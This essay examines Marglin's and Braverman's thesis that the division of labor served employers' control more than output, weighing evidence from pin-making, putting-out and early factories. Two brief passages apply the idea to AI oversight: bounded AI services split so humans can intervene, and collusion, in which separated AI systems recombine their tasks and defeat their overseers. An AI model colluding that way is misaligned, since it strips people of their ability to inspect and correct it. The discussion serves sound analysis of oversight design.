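# Division of labor as a means of control: from the pin workshop to AI systems split for oversight

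## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Division of labor means splitting work among people who each do part of it. Economists have mostly explained it by the extra output it brings. In 1974, two American writers put forward a rival explanation that gives more weight to control, meaning the power to decide what is done at work, how, at what pace and by whom, and to check that it was done. Workers who each do a small part of a craft are easier to direct and replace, so on this view an employer would have reason to divide the craft even if this did not increase output.

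The standard account comes from *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith had seen a small workshop where ten men made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, and he reckoned that an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty. He attributed the difference to three gains. First, workers become more dexterous. Boys who had never done anything but make nails could make over 2,300 a day, while a blacksmith who made nails only as a sideline seldom passed 1,000. Second, workers save the time lost changing tools and places, and in what Smith called sauntering between jobs. Third, they invent things, because a person who attends to one operation all day is likely to find an easier way of doing it. Smith's example was a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, and who tied a string to it so that the engine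 worked the valve and he could go and play.

Marglin (1974), in *What Do Bosses Do?*, rejected most of this. He examined two changes in British industry: the minute division of tasks under the putting-out system, in which a merchant supplied materials to people working at home and collected the product, and the gathering of workers into factories. He wrote that neither came about "primarily for reasons of technical superiority" and that both gave the capitalist a place in production and a larger share of the proceeds. Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, applied a related argument to twentieth-century factories and offices, focusing on the engineer Frederick Taylor's system of management.

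Their backgrounds had little in common. Stephen Marglin was a Harvard economist. Tinel (2013) points out in *Why and how do capitalists divide labor?* that Marglin worked largely with the standard tools of his profession and used history to attack its conclusions. Harry Braverman had left college within a year for lack of money. According to John Bellamy Foster's introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book, Braverman apprenticed as a coppersmith in a Brooklyn naval shipyard, later did layout and fitting in the steel shops of Youngstown, Ohio, and spent years in the Trotskyist movement before moving into publishing. In 1974 he was running Monthly Review Press, a socialist publishing house.

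The two works came out in the same year partly by accident, since Marglin's paper had been circulating at Harvard since 1971. But discontent with work had by then become a public subject. In 1973 a task force appointed by the US secretary of health, education and welfare reported, in *Work in America*, that significant numbers of workers disliked the quality of their working lives, and it blamed this for absenteeism, wildcat strikes and sabotage. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, adds that the left had taken a new interest in criticism of the factory. Both works opposed an academic view that Clark Kerr, John Dunlop and their co-authors had stated in 1960, that the separation of people into managers and managed was "inevitable and eternal". Braverman said that he started from a contradiction in this academic literature. It held that modern work demanded ever more skill,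 but also that work was breaking up into petty operations that could not hold anyone's interest, and sometimes the same writers made both claims.

### Dividing trades and dividing tasks

Both men were writing about the technical division of labor, which splits the manufacture of one product into small tasks for different workers. The social division of labor separates whole trades, such as farming and smithing, and exists in every known society. Braverman illustrated the difference with an example from the anthropologist Melville Herskovits. In some small societies, one woman makes pots for everyday use and another makes pots for religious rites, and each is a potter. Herskovits hardly ever found a group in which one woman gathered the clay, another shaped it and a third fired it.

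Arguments for dividing work between trades are easily confused with arguments for dividing the work within one trade. Smith himself went straight from his ten pin-makers to the separation of the farmer from the manufacturer, as if a single principle covered both. Few people doubt that a society in which everybody made their own shoes and nails would be poor, but that does not show that a man who can make a whole pin should spend his life making only pinheads.

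Within the workshop, Braverman distinguished dividing a process into steps from dividing those steps among workers. His example was a tinsmith making funnels. To make one, the tinsmith marks out the metal, cuts it, rolls it and solders it. To make a large batch, he cuts a pattern first, then does all the cutting, then all the rolling, and he builds clamps and fixtures that would not be worth making for a single funnel. Braverman thought that dividing the process in this way already secured most of what Smith had promised. What he called the detail worker appears only when an employer permanently assigns the cutting to one person and the soldering to another. Braverman held that this assignment adds a further, smaller saving of labor, which varies from one process to another.

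### Efficiency and cost to the employer

One method is technologically more efficient than another if it yields more output from the same inputs, which include how long and how hard people work. It is cheaper for the employer if he pays less per unit. More efficient methods are often cheaper, but a method can be cheaper without being more efficient. In an invented workshop, each worker earns a fixed wage of 10 shillings a day. Without supervision, a worker works 10 hours and makes 100 units. Under a foreman, he works 14 hours but slows down by the evening, and makes 120.

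| | Unsupervised day | Supervised day |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 10 | 14 |
| Units made | 100 | 120 |
| Units per hour | 10 | 8.6 |
| Day wage (shillings) | 10 | 10 |
| Labor cost per unit (shillings) | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| Worker's pay per hour (shillings) | 1.00 | 0.71 |

An hour of labor now yields about 14 percent less, but each unit costs the owner about 17 percent less in wages. At the old rate, 120 units would have cost him 12 shillings in wages, so he saves money as long as the foreman costs less than 2 shillings per worker per day. He can then undersell his neighbors, who must copy him or close. Supervised shops can therefore drive out the rest even though an hour of labor in them produces less, so profit cannot show that a method is technologically efficient. Marglin made this point about the factory, where discipline meant, in a phrase Tinel quotes, "a larger output in return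 for a greater input of labour".

The reverse inference is also unreliable. Suppose a better layout of the bench raises output to 11 units an hour, and the worker, who controls his own day, goes home after nine hours with 99 units made. The method is more efficient, but the owner's labor cost per unit has risen slightly. Hourly output can mislead as well. If the foreman had kept the day at 10 hours and driven the worker to make 120 units, output per hour would have risen to 12 through extra effort alone, with no gain in technological efficiency. Effort is much harder to work out from an account book than hours are.

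Dividing a job can also cut wage costs without anyone working faster. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early calculating engines, pointed out in 1832 that an employer who divides a job by skill need pay the high wage only for the part that needs the high skill. Braverman named this the Babbage principle. Berg quotes a description of Birmingham button-making from the 1760s by the clergyman Josiah Tucker. A man stamped metal buttons while a child put each one in place and took it away, and the man could stamp at least twice as many as he could alone. If he stamped exactly twice as many, output per person did not change. But the man earned 14 to 18 pence a day and the child one or two, so the labor cost of a button fell by nearly half. Whether that is a gain in efficiency depends on how the child's work is counted. The pair looks far more efficient than two men if an hour of the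 child's work is valued at the child's wage, but the gain disappears if it counts the same as any other hour of work. Berg thinks the low wage hid real abilities, especially nimble fingers, that employers did not pay for.

Some of the quarrel between Marglin and his critics comes from this ambiguity. The historian David Landes answered him in 1986 by defending specialization for what he called cost efficiency, which Berg explains as doing the job for less, with cheaper inputs, and so underselling others. Landes could be right about that without refuting Marglin's claim about output and inputs. The economist Oliver Williamson thought that the factory won because it saved transport, held smaller inventories and made quality easier to check. Making the same amount of cloth with fewer cart journeys saves inputs, even if the machines stay the same. So proving that organization mattered more than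 machinery does not prove that employers were after control.

### A strong thesis and a weak one

Readers have taken two different claims from this. The strong thesis is that dividing work into small tasks brought no gain in efficiency, and that employers did it for power and the profit that power gave them. The weak thesis is that control was one reason among several, and sometimes the deciding one.

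Marglin's article can be read as supporting either the strong or the weak thesis. Tinel says in one place that it holds that the division of labor did not raise productivity, but in another he allows that Marglin's objections to Smith leave room for "some modest improvements". The word "primarily" in Marglin's own statement suits the weak thesis better. Braverman clearly holds the weak thesis. He wrote that the capitalist counts his gains "in a double sense", in productivity and in management control. He thought the most compelling reason for dividing tasks was cheap labor (the Babbage principle), not control. The two motives overlap, since a worker who knows only one simple operation is easy to replace and bargains from a weaker position.

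The strong thesis is easier to refute. One well-measured case in which divided work yielded more, at the same hours and pace, would refute it as a general claim. Berg sides with Landes on this point. She calls Marglin's treatment of the division of labor facile, because the time lost in setting up did matter and specialization did improve dexterity. The weak thesis is too easy to support. Hardly any employer is indifferent to control, so a letter in which a mill owner praises discipline proves very little. Better evidence would be a choice that the pursuit of output can't explain, such as an employer keeping a division of labor that reduced output or rejecting an undivided method that worked just as well.

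The weak thesis is also relevant to artificial intelligence. The engineer Eric Drexler, for example, has proposed using many bounded AI services instead of a single general agent. Splitting AI capabilities for oversight would mean dividing a job that one system could do among several narrow systems, each with limited abilities, information or permissions. People could then inspect, correct or stop the work as it passes from one system to the next, and they might accept some loss of efficiency in return.

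### Four questions to put to each case

Factories and AI systems are different enough that comparing them requires care, so this section uses four questions to guide the comparison. One is who chose the division of labor and who gained by it. Braverman claimed that workers will happily break a process into steps but never voluntarily turn themselves into lifelong detail workers. If he was right, someone else always made that choice, and a trade whose members had permanently divided their own work would be evidence against him.

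It also makes little sense to say that an employer preferred control to efficiency if there was no workable way to organize the work without dividing it. Smith's figures are weak evidence on this point. He compared ten practiced men with ten who had never learned the trade, so his numbers measure training along with division. A fairer comparison would be between the pin workshop and a fully trained pin-maker who worked in batches, as the tinsmith did.

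The next question is how dividing the work affected output, hours, effort and wages. An answer has to keep these measures separate as far as the records allow, because the button-makers of Birmingham could seem to show a large gain in productivity or no such gain, depending on which measure one looks at.

The remaining question is whether the separated parts could recombine. Berg recalls a challenge that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson: if the capitalist added nothing, why didn't workers set up shop for themselves or hire the capital? Marglin thought they couldn't because the merchant kept the necessary knowledge to himself. Tinel objects that craftsmen still knew their whole trade when capitalists first employed them, but lacked the money to buy materials and to live on until the goods were sold. The answer matters to anyone who divides work to control it, because the control lasts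 only as long as the separation does. Collusion is coordination among separated workers or systems that defeats the purpose of separating them. A pin-maker who recombined the trade would have become independent of the merchant. If two clerks whom a bank has separated to prevent fraud recombine their tasks, the bank loses its safeguard, and people would lose theirs in the same way if AI systems they had separated for oversight recombined their tasks.

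## Pin-making and the merchant who divided it

Marglin asked whether the gains in Smith's pin workshop required anyone to do one small job for life. He agreed that workers lose time when they switch tasks, but argued that they could avoid most of that loss by staying at one operation for "days at a time, not for a life-time" (quoted in Tinel).

A lifelong specialist may save little time over a worker who changes operations only occasionally. Suppose a pin-maker works 12 hours a day and needs 20 minutes to put away one set of tools and set up another. If he changes operation every hour, he loses a third of his day. If he changes once a day, he loses less than 3 percent. If he changes once in a six-day week, he loses less than half a percent, which is all he would save by never changing. But a man who has spent a week making only pinheads has nothing to sell, so he needs money to live on until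 he has worked through the other steps.

Berg points out that John Stuart Mill rejected Smith's time-saving argument in the nineteenth century, before Marglin did, and thought artisans who used many tools for many operations were both more skilled and more productive.

Marglin conceded that Smith's argument about dexterity would be hard to counter for musicians, dancers or surgeons. He thought pin-making was different because the earnings of the various pin workers suggested that "these were no special skills". If people can quickly learn to fix the head on a pin, a lifetime of practice adds little. Babbage had similarly thought in 1832 that the specialist's advantage mattered mostly when a workshop was new, and that after three or four years other workers would not be far behind.

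But pay is a poor measure of skill. An overseer in a nineteenth-century Birmingham press shop, whom Berg quotes, complained that girls who started at nine were "not so nimble as if they came at 7". Silk manufacturers also took on girls very young, for their supple fingers. These employers believed that early practice made a difference, yet they paid very little for it. Low pay in pin-making therefore doesn't rule out real gains from practice.

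Later in *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith wrote that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations has no occasion to use his powers of invention, and Marglin cited this against him. Landes (1986) defended Smith in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* According to Berg, Landes conceded that repetitive work may not make the worker creative, but argued that it shows other people which movements a machine could copy. Babbage took much the same view. He thought that workers could improve their tools but that designing a machine took special skills, and that a machine became possible once each process needed only a simple tool. This help to invention is a real gain, but it comes from breaking the work into steps, which a pin-maker working in long batches also does.

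Marglin's reply is therefore strong on lost time, fairly strong on invention and weaker on dexterity.

### How the merchant became indispensable

If the gains in output were small, Marglin needed another reason for merchants to divide the work. He started from the guild craftsman, who made a whole article and sold it himself. Under the putting-out system, a merchant might give wire to one household to cut and point, and have another household make the heads. The family making heads could sell them to hardly anyone except the merchant, who also collected the shafts. On Marglin's account, the merchant became essential because he alone put the parts together, even though he brought no new tools or methods.

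Marglin called this strategy "divide and conquer" and compared it to the way colonial powers had exploited existing divisions among their subjects to make themselves indispensable. He wrote that a producer who could carry out all the steps would soon find that he "had no need to deal with the market for pins" through a merchant.

He illustrated the point with a man he knew who had gone to work for a master sandal maker. The master taught him everything about making sandals except how to buy leather. The man could have learned that by trial and error, but he didn't have the roughly $1,000 he would have had to spend on his mistakes. He remained an employee for as long as he stayed in the trade.

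The story doesn't quite fit the theory. The man could make a complete sandal, so nobody had divided the craft of sandal-making. The master kept to himself a part of the business side, the buying of materials. Tinel points out that the man's ignorance of leather held him back only because he was short of money, and thinks the story shows Marglin wavering between an explanation based on knowledge and one based on property. The difference matters in practice because a worker kept dependent by ignorance can leave once he learns the missing step, while a worker who lacks money may have to stay even if he knows the whole business.

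Marglin's history of putting-out contains both explanations. In Berg's summary, the merchant kept to himself the knowledge of how to buy materials and sell the product, and tied outworkers to him with debts and wage advances. Marglin later put more weight on organization. In a 1984 article that Landes quotes, Marglin wrote that the capitalist essentially contributes "not capital, but organizing ability". He added that production needed this ability only because the capitalist had imposed a form of organization that made him essential.

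### What Babbage's pin-makers earned

An employer could also have divided pin-making simply to save on wages, without hiding anything from anyone. The Babbage principle rests on this saving, which Babbage calculated for pins in chapter 19 of *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). For a pound of pins (5,546 of them), he listed who did each step, how long it took and what they earned.

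The last column below shows what each step would cost at the wage of the best-paid worker, the man who coated the pins with tin. He earned 6 shillings (72 pence) a day, which is 6 pence an hour over a 12-hour day.

| Step | Worker | Hours | Wage per day | Cost when divided (pence) | Cost at 6s a day (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the wire | Man | 0.36 | 3s 3d | 1.25 | 2.18 |
| Straightening the wire | Woman | 0.30 | 1s 0d | 0.28 | 1.80 |
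| | Girl | 0.30 | 0s 6d | 0.14 | 1.80 |
| Pointing | Man | 0.30 | 5s 3d | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| Twisting and cutting the heads | Boy | 0.04 | 0s 4½d | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| | Man | 0.04 | 5s 4½d | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Fixing the heads on | Woman | 4.00 | 1s 3d | 5.00 | 24.00 |
| Tinning | Man | 0.11 | 6s 0d | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| | Woman | 0.11 | 3s 0d | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Sticking the pins in paper | Woman | 2.13 | 1s 6d | 3.20 | 12.79 |
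| Total | | 7.69 | | 12.87 | 46.14 |

(Babbage's own costs do not match a 12-hour day exactly at every step, so the tinner's cost differs slightly between the two columns.)

A pound of pins costs about 13 pence in wages when ten people divide the work, and about 46 pence, or 3.6 times as much, when the tinner does everything. Babbage assumed for the sake of argument that the tinner could do every step as fast as the people who specialized in it, so the hours are the same and none of the saving comes from faster work. Nearly 29 of the 33 pence saved comes from fixing the heads and papering the pins. These two steps took four-fifths of the hours, and women did them for 1s 3d and 1s 6d a day.

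The size of the saving also depends on whom Babbage chose for the comparison. If an all-round worker earned what the wire drawer did, 3s 3d a day, the pins would cost 25 pence, still almost twice what they cost with the work divided. But if the woman who papered the pins learned every step, worked at the same speed, and still earned 1s 6d, the pins would cost 11.5 pence, less than with the work divided. Dividing the work saves the employer money because he can pay workers very different wages, but whether it also saves resources depends on why the wages differ.

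Babbage took wages as a measure of skill. If tinning really was a rare skill, it was wasteful to have the tinner fix heads. In the time he would need to make one pound of pins by himself, he could do his share of the tinning for about 72 pounds. A country with few such men could make far more pins by keeping them at tinning, so the division of labor would save scarce skill as well as money.

Dividing the work also saves on training. Babbage wrote that many trades expected an apprentice to serve five or seven years, partly so that his later work would repay the master for the early years when he was of little use. A boy who learned only one of the operations in making a needle would become useful much sooner. He would also spoil less material, because he would be learning one process instead of all of them. These savings are real, whoever receives the money. Babbage thought the apprentice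 could gain too, because competing masters might offer him a shorter term.

But the wages in the table also follow sex and age closely. The man and the woman who tinned the pins worked equally long, and he earned twice as much. Some of the difference may reflect harder or more skilled work, but the figures cannot show how much. In Berg's view, employers used the labor of women and children because it was cheap "for historical reasons". To the extent that she is right, dividing the work lowered the wage bill without saving any labor. The gain went to the employer, or to his customers if competition brought down the price of pins.

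Babbage expected division to lower wages further. Since a child could learn a single process early and soon earn money at it, more parents would raise their children to do it, and the extra workers would push pay down. Tinel notes that employers who divide their work also want more unskilled workers, and that Babbage did not explain at that point why this extra demand would not offset the extra supply.

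The table also qualifies what Marglin said about the pin-makers' earnings. His remark about skills fits the women who fixed the heads, but much less well the men who pointed the wire, since they earned more than four times as much.

Babbage's figures both support and weaken Marglin's larger argument. They show that an employer can profit from dividing work even when the division doesn't make it faster, which is close to what Marglin wanted to prove. But this employer doesn't need to make himself indispensable, and he would still divide the work if every pin-maker in England knew the whole trade. Tinel thinks Marglin's neglect of Babbage's principle is a serious weakness. Landes, who disagreed with Marglin about almost everything else, wrote that Braverman's revival of Babbage's idea was "badly needed".

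### Why workers didn't hire the capital

Paul Samuelson remarked in 1957 that in a perfectly competitive market "it doesn't matter who hires whom", so labor might as well hire capital. In *À quoi servent les patrons ?* (2004), a French introduction to Marglin's article, Tinel explains that Marglin treated the remark as typical of economists who had nothing to say about how firms organize production. The remark also raises the question of why pin-makers didn't hire capital and keep the merchant's share, and Landes began his reply to Marglin with a version of that question.

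In another invented example, a household of pin-makers spends 10 shillings a week on living and 5 on wire, and waits eight weeks between buying the wire and getting paid for the pins. It needs 120 shillings, or £6, to cover those weeks. At 5 percent interest, a loan of £6 costs 6 shillings a year. If the merchant keeps 2 shillings a week from the household's work, he takes £5 4s a year, about 17 times as much. In Samuelson's market, the household would take out the loan and do without the merchant. If it stays with him, either it cannot get such a loan, or it lacks some knowledge that he has, or he does something worth the money, such as finding buyers and bearing the loss when the pins don't sell.

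Berg thinks that outworkers depended on the merchant mainly because he could get credit and they couldn't, and that Marglin described this dependence without explaining it. Putting-out was a form of lending, since the merchant supplied the materials before he had anything to sell. Many outworkers were free in principle to buy materials and sell their goods elsewhere, but they owed money to one master and could not leave him. The historian T. S. Ashton judged that in the metalworking trades, debt to the employer was by far the most serious obstacle to a worker's economic liberty.

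This answers Samuelson even if the merchant had no secret, but it doesn't show that every merchant used debt this way. Berg adds that in the artisan trades of eighteenth-century France, masters and journeymen bargained over credit and debt at least as much as over wages. In England, neighbors of modest means had long lent to one another, and the merchants adapted this custom to their own advantage.

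Landes explained the merchants' origins more favorably, using the clock and watch trade as his example. In his account, as Berg reports it, workers specialized first, and the most enterprising of them then became merchant manufacturers. The work could be divided very finely. Landes cites a Swiss report of 1798–99 that put the number of workers involved in making a watch at 150, though he thought this was probably exaggerated.

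If watchmakers divided their own trade, that counts against Braverman's claim that workers never choose to become lifelong detail workers, and against Marglin's account, in which a merchant imposes the division from outside. But watchmaking may not be a good guide to pin-making. Someone who made watch springs could probably sell them to several watchmakers, while a woman who fixed heads on a merchant's pins had no product of her own. Berg also doubts that watchmaking still worked this way in England. By the seventeenth century, she writes, the big firms in London, Coventry and Liverpool were putting out watch movements and tools to rural workers in southwest Lancashire, whose work was already highly subdivided.

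### Regions with strong and weak workers

Berg thinks that neither Marglin's picture of putting-out nor Landes's was the general rule. In 1655 the nail workers of the West Midlands called the ironmongers who controlled their trade "Egyptian Taskmasters", and Berg finds similarly harsh merchants in framework knitting and the West Country woolen industry. But in the mid-eighteenth-century Lancashire cotton industry, many small dealers competed for the cottagers' work. One of them, Hulme, started out collecting calico with a one-horse cart, then moved up to two horses, a wagon, and eventually as many wagons as his business needed.

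Elsewhere it was hard to say who was independent. A Sheffield journeyman might work for someone else, but he had his own tools and forge. A small master in Birmingham was his own boss, though he might work fairly regularly for one buyer.

Berg attributes much of this variation to the supply of labor. In the East Midlands, where too many people were looking for work, framework knitters worked under a highly exploitative putting-out system. The Lancashire cotton industry also used putting-out from the beginning, but workers there were scarcer and had some control over the middlemen. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, the way people held and used land limited the supply of labor, and artisans kept their position well into the nineteenth century. In Coventry, the traditions of the town corporation similarly protected ribbon weavers and watchmakers.

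The comparison between Lancashire and the East Midlands does not fit "divide and conquer" well. Both regions used putting-out, yet merchants had much more power in one than in the other. Berg did not measure how finely each trade divided its tasks, so the comparison is not controlled. But it suggests that dividing the work did not give a merchant power unless his workers also had few other options.

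### Lost knowledge as a result of division

Tinel's main objection is that ignorance of the craft cannot explain why workers submitted to the merchant, because they would have had to lose their knowledge before he arrived. In Marglin's own history, the craftsmen could at first make the whole product, and they lost that ability because capitalists divided the work.

Tinel, following Marx, proposes a different sequence, in which craftsmen first lacked money and came to depend on an employer for their living. The employer could then break up the trade and give each of them a small part of it. After that, only the workers as a group knew the whole trade, and a worker who left took just one part of that knowledge with him. Marx called the early stage formal subordination, because the employer's power came from the worker's need for a wage, while the worker still controlled how he did the job.

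This objection is convincing against Marglin's account of how merchants gained their position, but weaker against his account of how they kept it. A craftsman's children might learn only to point wire or fix heads. They would then lack the knowledge as well as the money, and a loan alone would no longer free them. Babbage's remark about parents bringing up their children to a single process describes how this could happen. Division can therefore cause a loss of knowledge that later helps keep the division in place.

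Even then, the division of tasks did not by itself stop the separated workers from forming a partnership. A wire drawer, a pointer and a few women who fixed heads knew enough between them to make pins. But they would have had to find one another, agree on how to share the proceeds, buy wire and wait for their money. The last two would have been hardest for people already in debt to a merchant.

Putting-out also gave the merchant only part of the control that Marglin thought the merchant wanted. In a passage reprinted in *Capital and Labour* (Nichols 1980), Marglin wrote that minute specialization took away workers' control over the product but left them in control of when and how hard they worked. A woman who fixed pinheads at home could not sell them to anyone else, but she could still stop work when she liked. Marglin thought employers ended this freedom by moving the work into factories.

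## Factories that used the same tools as cottages

Marglin thought employers brought workers into factories to supervise them and decide when and how hard they worked. Historians have usually said that spinners and weavers had to move to factories because a water wheel or steam engine was too big for a cottage. In the part of his article that Nichols reprints, Marglin tested this explanation by looking for factories and cottages that used the same equipment. If a factory could make a profit with the tools people had at home, powered machinery could not be the reason for bringing them in.

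### Hand tools under one roof

One of his main cases was Benjamin Gott, who started a woolen factory in Yorkshire in 1793. Gott used steam for scribbling, a rough first combing of the wool, and for fulling, which thickens the woven cloth. Spinning and weaving come between these two steps. Gott never used power for either in about 25 years as a factory master, yet he seems to have made a satisfactory profit. He didn't need to have the spinning and weaving done on the premises, because scribbling and fulling were normally a separate trade when he began. He could have sent the wool out to cottages and taken back cloth.

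Other wool manufacturers did something similar. The spinning jenny, which turned several spindles at once, was the basic machine in both cottages and factories until well into the nineteenth century. Yet the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought that by 1803 the clothiers had almost finished moving spinning into their own "spinning houses".

Weavers also worked in handloom sheds. Duncan Bythell, a historian of the cotton trade, found many with 20 or more looms and a few with as many as 150 or 200. Such sheds appear in newspaper notices as early as the 1780s, long before the power loom was practical, so their owners were not just imitating power-loom factories. In Warrington, Peter Stubs gathered scattered file-makers into one works. His biographer, T. S. Ashton, attributed this to the need for supervision and found no compelling technical reason for it.

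The comparison works only if the tools were the same. Marglin found no evidence that a loom in a shed differed from a loom in a weaver's house. The jenny is a less certain case. Berg writes that cottagers in Lancashire used jennies with 12 to 16 spindles, but Ralph Mather, a critic of the new machines, complained in 1780 of cotton jennies with one or two hundred spindles and a single operator. A spinner in a jenny factory could therefore make far more yarn than a spinner using a "jenny" at home. Gott's case is doubtful for another reason. His hand spinners and weavers did the work between two steam-powered steps, so he may have kept them on site to avoid carting and delay.

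The handloom sheds are better evidence because they needed no engine. But they never became the usual way to weave cotton, and they seem to have been a minority in other branches of weaving too. The historian Abbott Payson Usher gave figures for 1840, without a source, in which factories held 545 of the 1,930 handlooms in the Coventry ribbon district (28 percent) and 656 of the 3,398 around Norwich (19 percent). If supervision alone had given employers a large advantage, the sheds should have driven out the cottages, but after half a century they had not.

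### Short weeks and missing wool

Marglin's explanation of why employers wanted supervision starts with the effect of higher pay. Suppose a woman who spins at home wants 6 shillings a week and would rather have free time than earn more. At a shilling per pound of yarn, she spins six pounds. When trade is good, the merchant raises the rate to 1s 6d. She now earns her 6 shillings from four pounds and then stops, so he pays 50% more per pound and gets a third less yarn.

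When people work less as their pay rises, economists call it a backward-bending supply of labor. Marglin pointed out that this behavior is sensible. Higher pay means a worker loses more money by taking an hour off, but it also makes the worker better able to afford one, and either effect can be stronger. A merchant in a competitive market could have hired more spinners at the going rate. But according to Marglin, a few merchants dominated each district, and for them a fall in how much local people were willing to work was disastrous.

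Employers complained about it. A writer on the wool trade argued in 1747 that lower wages would be "a national blessing", because a man who could live on three days' work would be idle and drunk for the rest of the week. Arthur Young, who toured northern England in 1769, found that the cotton manufacturers of Manchester thought nothing helped them more than high food prices. These men had an interest in cheap labor, and they did not measure anybody's hours.

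The merchant also had to leave his materials in other people's homes. A worker could swap good wool for bad, wet the wool to make it heavier, or sell some of it. In 1824 a correspondent of the *Blackburn Mail* claimed that embezzlement affected at least a sixth of cotton production and recommended power looms or handloom factories as the cure.

Employers first tried to control domestic woolen workers through the law. An act of 1749 gave these workers 21 days to finish and return their work, and Parliament cut this to eight days in 1777. An act of 1777 also allowed searches of a worker's home on mere suspicion of embezzlement. If the searchers found suspicious goods, the worker had to prove his innocence. But the laws were cumbersome to enforce because workers were spread over a wide area, and Marglin suspected that magistrates from the landed gentry didn't always share the manufacturers'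 concerns. In a factory, a foreman could keep track of both the workers' time and the wool.

Marglin thought stopping theft and deceit was no more a gain in efficiency than lengthening hours, since it simply lowered workers' real income. He was right about the wool that workers stole and sold, since somebody still used it. He was less right about the rest, because wet or badly spun wool makes worse cloth, and the time workers spent hiding faults and merchants spent looking for them produced nothing.

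The size of the losses is also disputed. Langlois (1996), in *The Coevolution of Technology and Organization in the Transition to the Factory*, cites the historian S. R. H. Jones, who argued that merchants expected some embezzlement and paid lower rates to make up for it. Landes thought much of the stealing was a response to merchants who were cutting piece rates by indirect means.

### Roller spinning before and after Arkwright

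Powered factories first triumphed in cotton spinning, so it was the hardest case for Marglin. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine, the water frame, in 1769. It drew out the cotton between rollers, as an earlier machine by John Wyatt and Lewis Paul of Birmingham had done. Wyatt and Paul failed, but Arkwright became rich. The historian Paul Mantoux thought that the two machines differed only in minor details, and Marglin concluded that the owners fared differently because of how they managed their workers.

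He took this idea from Andrew Ure, whose 1835 book praised the factory system. Ure said that Arkwright's main difficulty had been training people "to renounce their desultory habits of work". Ure thought Wyatt was too gentle to do this, and that it took a man with the nerve of Napoleon.

Letters from the earlier venture do show trouble with labor. Edward Cave, who had a license for the machine, wrote to Paul that fewer than half his people had come to work that day. When Wyatt visited the mill at Northampton in 1743, only four frames were regularly running because there were seldom enough hands for a fifth. A month later, Cave's deputy reported that the workers had done as much in four days as they used to do in a week. The manager had bought four handkerchiefs and hung them over the machines as prizes for the girls who did the most work.

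This is thin evidence that bad management sank the business. Workers may have stayed away because the pay was low, and the pay may have been low because the machine did not spin well enough to support more. No model of Wyatt's machine survives, and Alfred Wadsworth and Julia Mann, who wrote a history of the Lancashire cotton trade, disagreed with Mantoux about how closely it resembled Arkwright's. Marglin also thought it remarkable that nobody made a success of Wyatt's invention before Arkwright, if its defects were mainly technical. But a long run of failures is to be expected from a machine that needed further improvement. Ure wrote some sixty years after Arkwright's first mills, and he admired the system Arkwright had founded.

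Berg points out that the water frame of 1769 was a small machine that the operator turned with a handle. She quotes a historian who said that a replica in the Science Museum in London "spins beautifully" and concluded that people could have used small water frames at home, as they used the jenny. But Arkwright's partnership licensed the machine only in units of a thousand spindles, which were economic only in a water-powered mill.

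According to the historian, the partners wanted to protect the patent, because anyone with a small frame could have copied it in the privacy of a cottage. This fits Marglin's general argument that patent owners favored factories because they could catch pirates there more easily.

The evidence for this motive is weak, however. It is well established that a person could turn the early machine by hand, but the reason for the large licenses is conjecture. The historian wrote "I suspect" when he named Arkwright as the man behind the decision, and wrote that someone in the partnership "must have realised" the danger of copying. Berg quotes no letter or contract in which a partner gives this reason. The partners might also have preferred to collect large fees from a few rich mill owners because this was less trouble than collecting small ones from hundreds of cottagers.

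Other facts make patents look less important. Arkwright could not stop his imitators even with the machines in mills. In Birmingham, where small workshops dominated, inventors held more patents until the 1850s than anywhere else outside London. Machines hidden in cottages were also sometimes discovered. James Hargreaves, who invented the jenny, was an outworker for the manufacturer Robert Peel, who noticed that Hargreaves's household was producing more and better yarn. Peel got the secret out of Hargreaves and made it public.

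Even if the conjecture is correct, the partners were trying to control people who might copy the machine, and controlling spinners was at most a by-product. The licenses would still matter to Marglin's case, because they would show that the owners' interests helped decide which version of a machine came into use, but they would not show that the small version could have competed. We can't tell from a replica that spins well how much yarn a cottager could have made in a day, or at what cost. After Arkwright lost the patent in 1785, anyone could legally have built small frames. Berg writes that by then nobody thought of using the technique on a small scale, which could mean that people overlooked a good alternative out of habit or that the alternative was never much good.

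### Landes on machines

Landes agreed that employers wanted more control over work, and Marglin had taken much of his argument on this point from Landes's earlier book. But Landes thought cottage industry was too cheap for supervision alone to displace it. As Langlois explains, rural people worked for low pay, partly because many also farmed. They owned their tools, so a merchant had few fixed costs to cover when trade was bad. Landes wrote that factories succeeded through "not the wish, but the muscle", meaning machines and engines.

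This explains why the handloom sheds remained a minority and why cotton mills spread so quickly. It is also supported by Mather's complaint in 1780 that Arkwright's machines, tended by a few children and an overseer, did work that would have employed ten adults. A gain that large can't come from making people work harder.

Landes also claimed, wrongly as Berg shows, that there was almost no resistance to the early textile machines. In 1779 rioters attacked ten factories and effectively destroyed Birkacre, a mill in which Arkwright was a partner. Arkwright's supporters collected 1,500 small arms and a battery of cannon at his mill in Cromford. But the riots barely weaken Landes's main argument, since people would have had little reason to attack a machine that couldn't undersell hand spinners.

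Langlois's account is less able to explain Gott and Stubs, who brought hand workers together without giving them powered machines. It also doesn't explain why a powered machine had to belong to a capitalist who hired the people using it. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, artisan clothiers ran cooperative mills. The silk industry had "cottage factories" that combined central power with putting-out, though Langlois thinks this arrangement was barely workable. He also repeats the economist Axel Leijonhufvud's question of why factories survived the arrival of small electric motors if they existed because of central power.

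The new machines also did not spread everywhere at once. Berg cites figures from the historian William Reddy showing that, on the eve of the French Revolution, England had 20,000 jennies and 200 mills of Arkwright's type, while France had fewer than 900 jennies and eight such mills. Cheaper labor or smaller markets might explain some of this gap, but Landes's account of an irresistible technology does not explain it without some such factor.

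### Lower transaction costs

Williamson credited the factory with savings such as less transport and less theft. These are savings in transaction costs, the costs of arranging and checking work rather than doing it. His account fits Gott well, since all Gott's steps were in one place. It may also fit Stubs, if supervision improved the files.

But a handloom shed that made money with ordinary looms supports Williamson and Marglin equally well, and only records of costs and hours could distinguish between their explanations.

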